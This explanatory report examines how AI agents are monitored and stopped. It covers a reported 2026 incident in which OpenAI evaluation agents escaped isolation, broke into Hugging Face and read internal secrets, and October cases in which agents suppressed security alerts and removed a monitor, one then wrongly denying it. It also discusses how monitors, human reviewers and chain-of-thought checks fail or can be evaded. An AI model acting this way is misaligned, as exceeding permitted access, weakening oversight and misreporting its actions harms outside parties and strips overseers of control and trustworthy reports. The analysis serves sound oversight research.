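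The breach began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them without some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. A later replay suggested that OpenAI's current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

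OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous. Full coverage is also expensive, since monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach.

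Other warnings did reach OpenAI's staff:

| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise the message board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
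| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service that agents had overloaded | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff began stopping the evaluations five and a half hours later |

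Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, the tool was running, it detected the agents' activity, and its alert reached people who correctly identified the source. The response failed because they decided that the activity could continue, a judgement that more sensitive detection would not have corrected.

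According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first executed code at Hugging Face on the afternoon of 11 July, so OpenAI had 88 hours to stop them. The alert came on 19 July, 276 hours after the agents regained access, and staff began stopping the evaluations about six hours later. Even an instant response to the alert would have been nearly eight days too late to prevent the code execution at Hugging Face.

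However, it would have helped OpenAI itself. Within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, the agents had read 956 secrets such as keys and passwords, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster before staff began stopping the evaluations.

Shutting the models down was slow too. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research models involved, but it had missed a version that was still in use, which it later found and shut down on 29 July.

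### September and October

In September, a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a responder began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Today, staff could investigate while the run was still under way. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

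Whether the 18-minute response was fast enough depends on what counts as harm. The isolation had already failed and the model had contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the aim was to prevent a break-in at another company, the response left plenty of time, since the agents' break-in in July took 88 hours. But September's incident is known because the monitors caught it, so it doesn't show how often they miss such incidents.

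The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases in which agents weakened monitoring during internal coding tasks. On 3 October, an agent suppressed automatic security alerts after applying an instruction about Slack messages to safety notifications as well. On 6 October, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying some code, and later wrongly denied having done so. OpenAI did not class either case among its most severe. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring.

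These failures would need different checks. An hourly test alert would reveal suppressed notifications if it took the same route as the real ones. The missing monitor would be harder to notice, because a new copy of the code that never had a monitor has never sent a heartbeat, so no heartbeat can stop and alert staff. To find it, staff need a list of running jobs and the monitor each should have, compiled without relying on the agent, since its own report may be wrong.

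These cases also undermine the earlier formulas, which are based on the assumption that keys expire and settings change regardless of what the agents do. If an agent can remove its monitor, the monitor may be most likely to be missing when the agent is behaving badly.

### Making agents ask for permission

If the command for an ordinary emergency stop never arrives, the agents carry on. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that instead requires agents to have permission to continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. A central service gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the *inference engine* (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission. A monitoring system can stop a job by asking the service to mark the job's number as terminated. The engine then refuses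 the job's requests.

If the service goes down, the engine refuses all requests, so Control Room fails closed. The Insider reports that at launch this applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system. A long outage would halt much of OpenAI's research, so the company has a strong reason to keep the service running.

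OpenAI put the check in the engine because its research code is scattered across many projects and changes often. The October cases suggest another advantage, which is that an agent editing research code can't delete the check unless it also gains access to the engine.

This design makes some failures visible at once. Every request uses the connection to the central service, so a broken connection would stop work and staff would notice. But an engine that requested permission and then ignored a refusal would appear normal until somebody tried to stop a job. Staff could look for this latent failure by regularly terminating a dummy job and checking that its model produces no more output.

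According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from storing recent permissions for a short time to handle the number of requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the service receives the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do. The research program may also keep running after it loses access to the model. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system.

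Customers' agents have less protection. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that coverage depends on how a customer's program sends its requests. The monitor can stop the conversation for some requests but can only send alerts for others, and it doesn't cover requests sent through the Chat Completions interface. It reviews actions asynchronously, without making the agent wait, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor flags it. An alert that reports a pause confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether the agent stopped and what it had already done.

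### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

In June, the evaluation continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI announced in August that staff paged about a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule might not have changed the decision in June, though. The alert was real and the responders knew what had caused it, but they judged that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI is therefore also setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

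Several published targets make it possible to estimate how long the whole chain should take for frontier training runs:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Time between checks on an agent | No more than 30 minutes, which OpenAI is working towards |
| Time from detection to alert | 30 minutes |
| Time for staff to rule out a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| Time to stop the model's output | 35 seconds |

These add up to about an hour and a half. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, so the usual total should be shorter. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets, if the company had classed the alert as severe. But a 90-minute response would be far too slow to stop an agent that needs only ten minutes.

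OpenAI's eventual aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, and some critical alerts already pause a workload while staff investigate. Automatic shutdown removes the response delay, but it also stops harmless work that a person would have allowed to continue. Let p be the chance that an alert is real and q the chance that a real problem causes harm while staff are still deciding. If the harm costs H and a wrongful pause costs C, an immediate pause is better than waiting when:

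p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the payment service adds a stricter alarm that catches five harmful actions a week and wrongly flags ten harmless ones, so p is one third. If harm nearly always follows within seconds, q is close to one, and an automatic pause is worthwhile when the harm costs more than twice as much as a wrongful pause. If harm takes four hours on average to occur, is equally likely at any moment, and staff need 30 minutes to decide, q is about 12%. An automatic pause is then worthwhile only when the harm costs more than about 17 times as much as a wrongful pause, because staff would usually stop the agent in time without it.

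Fewer than 1% of the primary monitor's ordinary flags are real, so shutting down automatically on one would be justified only if the harm were over 100 times as bad as a wrongful pause, even if the harm would follow immediately. Automatic shutdown therefore suits alarms that are rarely false and harms that happen quickly.

A company can also make wrongful pauses less disruptive. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running sessions that pauses the work and alerts the user, who can let it continue after a false alarm. But the company's guide for developers describes no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so a false alarm can disrupt the customer's work much more.

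The right balance at OpenAI is hard to judge from outside because there is no public figure for p. CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those interventions followed false alerts.

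## People as the backup

Most automated monitors ultimately have a person as a backup, such as an engineer who answers a page or a customer who has to approve an agent's next step. This person may be awake, willing and looking at the right screen, and still not catch what the monitor missed. Psychologists have studied four reasons for this. Attention falls during a long watch, people overlook targets that rarely appear, they tend to accept what a machine tells them (*automation bias*), and they lose skills they don't use.

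Skill loss is a latent failure, like an expired access key, and a good test would reveal it. An ordinary proof test is less likely to reveal the other weaknesses.

| Weakness | Is it a latent failure? | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls during a watch | Yes, but it lasts only until the next break | To come late in the watch, without warning |
| People overlook rare targets | No, the person is working as usual | Bad cases as rare as in the real work |
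| Automation bias | No, the error happens at the moment of decision | Cases in which the machine is wrong |
| Skills fade | Yes, and it can last for years | The whole task, done without the machine |

### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens over the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, reports that the crews missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a simple test.

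In the set-up Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move in a circle on a plain white surface, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Those who did this for one or two hours without a break missed more skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed low. Others had a half-hour break then and recovered fully. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the initial drop at about 10%, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In many later experiments with other tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

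Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes two main explanations. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. They may also stop looking for a while. The explanations are hard to separate because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. The cause matters to employers because a reluctant observer might report more if nobody were blamed for false alarms, while a tired one needs a rest.

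A lapse of attention is a latent failure in the sense that nobody else can see it, but a test can easily miss it. A test alert at the start of a shift reaches a fresh observer, and a later one may itself restore the observer's attention. In one version of Mackworth's experiment, participants also waited for instructions by telephone. After an hour, a single message encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply.

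This weakness matters less for an on-call engineer, who waits for a page, than for someone who has to supervise an agent continuously and step in if it goes wrong.

### Targets that rarely appear

People also miss rare things when they check every case instead of waiting for something to happen. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects and give an answer for every image. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided sooner that an image contained none.

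Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professionals, too, missed more threats when threats were rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

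People may miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too soon. Some may also get so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the button before they have finished looking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering thoughts.

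At the invented payment service, the primary monitor flags 1,009 actions a week, nine of them harmful. A reviewer who checks these flags would find that about 0.9% are harmful, which is close to the rare condition in the 2005 experiment. Reading payment records isn't the same as searching a picture, but if the reviewer also missed 30% of the harmful payments, about 2.7 that the monitor had stopped would go out each week. The monitor itself misses one a week, so the total would rise from one to about 3.7.

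To catch what the monitor missed, the reviewer would have to read the roughly 99,000 actions it passed, one of which is harmful. At 30 seconds each, that would take 825 hours a week, and the target would be about a thousand times rarer than in the experiment.

None of this is a latent failure, because the reviewer has not changed since being hired. But a test can badly underestimate the reviewer's miss rate. If half of the test cases are harmful, the reviewer may miss 7% of the harmful ones, then miss 30% on the job, where harmful cases are rarer.

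### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review in *AI & Society* of 35 studies published since 2015, found that the causes include a person's expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort needed to check an answer, as well as too much trust in machines. Explanations from the AI system don't reliably help, since very technical or very simple ones can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced staff.

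Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strong the effect can be in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
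|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the machine's advice was wrong. An employer could easily overlook this. If the machine were right 95% of the time, these radiologists would grade about 80% of cases correctly overall, and in nearly all of those the machine would have been right too.

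When a reviewer accepts a machine's wrong advice, the result is closer to a common-cause failure, because the machine's mistake produces the human one. It isn't a latent failure, since the reviewer was working properly until the advice arrived. In principle, a company can avoid the problem by asking for the reviewer's judgment before showing the machine's verdict. That doesn't work with a queue of flagged cases, because the reviewer already knows the machine flagged everything in it. The company would have to mix in some unflagged cases.

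### Skills that fade

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Doctors used it in some procedures but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares procedures done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

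The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of procedures, which is also lower than the earlier rate. Unless the system was useless, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got out of the habit of searching carefully, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

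Some skills fade more than others without practice. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. People who supervise AI agents rely almost entirely on cognitive skills.

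### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the task they are worst prepared for. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, and some of her premises apply to AI agents better than others.

Her starting point is that designers automate whatever they know how to automate. Operators keep the remaining tasks and gain a new one, which is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. This fairly describes most work with AI agents.

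Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, points out that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A plant can use an automatic alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Test alerts now solve part of this problem.

Another premise is that when a company installs a machine because it makes better or faster decisions than its operators, the operators can't properly check it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This is less convincing for some AI work, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. A clerk can compare the account number on an invoice with last month's in a few seconds, however the agent reached its decision. An engineer who has to approve thousands of lines of new code has no similarly quick check.

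Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of how the process behaves, which people get mainly by running it. Bainbridge adds that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors will lack. A company that replaces its invoice clerks with agents may have good reviewers for a few years because the reviewers used to be clerks.

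Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. In manually run plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time. OpenAI's responders, who get 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, presumably spend part of it finding out what the agent has been doing.

Finally, operators take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would on an ordinary day.

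These premises give good reason to expect little from a human backup, but they don't show that automation makes a system less safe. Suppose that operators in a manual plant face 100 emergencies a year and mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. If automation reduces the emergencies to two a year, and operators who are out of practice mishandle half of them, there is only one accident a year. Someone who wrongly assumed that the operators still mishandle 5% would expect one accident every ten years instead of one a year.

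Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. She noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

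| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay before braking |
| About 1 second | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver turned the wheel |

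Uber's self-driving test car hit a pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking for a hazard, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the driver had a chance to take control. But the alarm sounded only after the delay, a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond. The design worked only if the driver had already seen the danger without help.

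The driver hadn't been watching the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, according to the board. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had put two employees in each test car until the autumn before the crash, when it reduced the number to one. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, so her inattention went undetected.

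The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under ten miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that Uber had disabled a far more dependable backup than the human operator it kept. Like the mechanical element on the flare drum, Volvo's system responded directly to the danger and didn't need anyone to pay attention.

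The crash is better evidence about design than about the decline that Mackworth measured, because the phone was an additional distraction. Uber's software delayed braking, which was acceptable only because a driver was there to step in, and nobody was checking on the driver.

After the crash, Uber returned to two employees per car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and began monitoring its drivers in real time. The second employee may have been the least useful of these changes. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) that two people in a flight simulation were just as likely as one to miss a problem that the automation hadn't reported.

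### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that the figure had risen to 97%.

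A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what they see, especially when the decision is large and infrequent.

Anthropic also ran a direct test. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue, habit and the rarity of bad commands could all have contributed to this decline, and the experiment can't separate them.

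The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for a new feature, *auto mode*, in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

In these results, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

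Auto mode uses the person as a backup in one situation. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who may not have looked at the session for hours, then has to judge an agent that keeps trying risky things. But the requests in such a session are new to the user, and more of them are likely to be dangerous, so the rare-target problem should be smaller. Anthropic has published no figures on how well people judge these requests.

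Many people will also switch off a safeguard that interrupts them with requests dozens of times a day, and it will then be off when they need it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. For most of these users, the rules allow practically any command.

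### The load of alerts

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare monitoring agents to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They cite a figure that 71% of these analysts experience burnout. They add that reviewing an agent's decisions often takes specialist knowledge. For example, a reviewer at a bank has to decide whether an agent that rejected a customer made a defensible judgment or discriminated.

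If each flag at the payment service takes five minutes to review, 1,009 flags a week take 84 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. A single reviewer working 40 hours would have less than two and a half minutes for each. A second monitor that raised the number of flags to about 1,500 would bring the work to 125 hours. Unless the company hired more people, reviewers would have less time for each flag, so adding the automated backup would weaken the human one.

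### Remedies and their measured effects

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining attention. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection and response speed. Urging people to pay attention had no effect in Mackworth's experiments. Shorter shifts are therefore sensible for anyone who watches agents continuously, but rest doesn't address the rarity of harmful actions or the loss of skill.

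Training has mixed results. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes 16 volunteers who got better at finding knives in X-ray images, but not when the knives were a different size. A newer method may work for a wider range of objects. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that teaching novices to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item, so that anything else would stand out, worked in simulated screening. The equivalent for payments would be to train staff thoroughly in what ordinary invoices look like.

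Training people about automation bias seems to help with only one of its two errors. In the study of flight crews by Skitka and colleagues, it made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no more likely to notice what the automation had failed to report. Even the first benefit may be modest. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases and a language model's advice to 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73%.

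Whether accountability reduces people's errors depends on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of omission and commission than people who were accountable for something else or for nothing. A company that judges its reviewers by the number of alerts they close may therefore gain little from holding them accountable.

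The evidence on motivation is weaker for rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but didn't shrink the gap between rare and common targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the gap, although rarity still had the stronger influence. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from people's own interest in the task and from misleading feedback about their results, though an employer probably couldn't keep up the misleading feedback for long.

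### Seeded cases

Airports in many countries use *threat image projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately if they have spotted a fake. Managers use the results to find screeners who need more training. Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether inserting fake targets also helps people find real ones.

In one experiment, 102 students searched displays of 12 shapes for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the ordinary version, one display in ten contained a T. In another version, half of the students also saw 50 extra displays, all with a T and all followed by feedback, which raised the overall share to a quarter. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. The other half saw their extra displays in a single block. Averaged across both halves, students searched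 for 3.0 seconds before deciding that there was no T, compared with 2.8 seconds in the ordinary version.

In further experiments, the students searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the seeded cases. The benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. Seeded cases are therefore likely to help with the kinds of fraud they resemble and do little for new kinds.

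*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports a more encouraging result with real screeners, who searched five sets of bags. Threats were frequent only in the fourth set, where the screeners found a larger share of them, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found inserted cases no better than having two people read each image.

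The payment service could add 50 invented frauds a week to the reviewer's queue. This would raise the share of harmful cases from 0.9% to 5.6% and add about four hours of work a week. The company could also measure what share of the invented frauds the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 80%, the measurement would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points after one week and about six after four weeks, so a serious decline would show up within a month. The invented payments would need a separate block later in the process, so that no money leaves when the reviewer approves one by mistake.

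### A regular share of the work

Bainbridge's suggestion of regular manual work has some experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), had people fly a simulator in which software monitored the engines for faults. Some of them did this task themselves for ten minutes partway through. They later noticed more of the software's failures than people who had left the task to the software throughout.

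The evidence on long-term skill is less favourable than the evidence on attention within a few sessions. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate in those unaided procedures fell. If the AI system caused the fall, doing a large share of the work unaided did not prevent it.

The payment service could have its reviewers process 20 randomly chosen invoices a week from start to finish, without seeing the agent's version. This would keep them familiar with ordinary invoices, and comparing their decisions with the agent's would show whether the reviewers or the agent had missed something. But with one harmful action in 10,000, the reviewers would almost never see a real fraud, so they would still need seeded cases to practise on.

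## Keeping an automated monitor current and exercised

An automated monitor can keep running without fatigue and still become less effective as the agents it watches and their work change.

### How a running monitor falls behind

The most obvious change is a new model behind a company's agents. Suppose the payment service's developers built their monitor from examples of an older model, which worked in many small steps. A newer model may do the same work in a few large steps, so a fraud that once took ten actions may take only one. An activation probe is even more vulnerable to a model change, because it measures the internal activity of one model, and the same pattern may mean something else in its successor. The new agents may also write down less of their reasoning, which weakens any monitor that reads it.

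Traffic can change while the agents stay the same. If the service expands to another country, invoices arrive in formats and currencies that the monitor has rarely processed.

A monitor may also catch fewer cases after a company replaces its model, even with a generally better one, if the company keeps instructions written for the old model. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two sibling models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that this was partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol.

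Thresholds also go out of date. Suppose the payment service's monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 53. Harmless actions score 30 on average and harmful ones 66, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The monitor misses about 10% of harmful actions and flags about 1% of harmless ones, as in the earlier examples.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
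|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents and traffic | 53 | 10% | 1% |
| New agents' harmful actions score five points lower | 53 | 21% | 1% |
| The same, after staff lower the threshold | 48 | 10% | 3.6% |
| New customers' harmless actions score five points higher | 53 | 10% | 3.6% |
| The same, after staff raise the threshold | 58 | 21% | 1% |

When the new agents arrive, the misses double, but the total number of flags barely changes. With the new customers, false alarms rise from 1,000 to about 3,600 a week, which staff would notice at once. The natural response is to raise the threshold, which also doubles the misses.

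An idle backup is harder to keep current than a monitor in regular use because it produces no flags to review. Its threshold stays where someone set it at installation, perhaps several agent models ago.

### Measuring how readable a model's reasoning is

Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, or written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the relevant information may be missing from the reasoning, or may be in a form the monitor can't follow. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. For example, a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow a long multiplication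 if the agent skips that step.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of monitorability, with 24 test environments between them. They fall into three kinds.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it | Whether the change influenced the behaviour |
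| Process | Set a task with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task whose result they can check reliably, such as a coding test that a model can cheat on | Whether the result has the property, here cheating |

The researchers score the results with a measure called *g-mean²*, the square of the geometric mean of two rates. In its basic form it is:

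g-mean² = share of positive cases identified × share of negative cases cleared

The payment service's monitor identifies 90% of harmful actions and clears 99% of harmless ones, so it would score 0.89. A monitor that flagged everything or nothing would score zero, and one that decided by coin toss would score 0.25. The measure ignores how rare harmful actions are, so the payment monitor would score 0.89 even though fewer than 1% of the actions it flags are harmful.

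An intervention test needs a further step, because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. The researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hinted answer appears 12 times with the hint and three times without it, the hint accounts for about nine of the 12, and only those nine contain an influence that the monitor could detect.

OpenAI's first results, in December 2025, were fairly reassuring. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined, though it warned that much larger runs could do so. There were exceptions, including very low monitorability in one test of whether a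 monitor could detect reasoning about flattering the user.

The same research suggested ways to make agents easier to monitor. One is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. It can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is more informative to a monitor. This takes more computing power and slightly reduces ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Staff can also ask the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and have the monitor read its reasoning about that question, which helped more than reading the agent's reply alone. Follow-up questions use extra computing power only when staff ask them, so a payment service could reserve them for large payments.

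### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase from the *system card*, the safety document published with the model. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context. Because this compares the models at similar lengths, differences in output length can't fully explain the decrease.

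OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but noted that most of the findings came from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the risk may apply mainly to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

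Better behaviour can offset poorer monitoring, but it also makes the monitor's decline harder to see. Suppose new agents at the payment service attempt five harmful actions a week instead of ten, while the monitor's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. One harmful action a week still gets through, but the monitor now catches four instead of nine. Staff who counted only the caught actions would conclude that harmful behaviour had fallen by more than half. Similarly, a note added on 9 September to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

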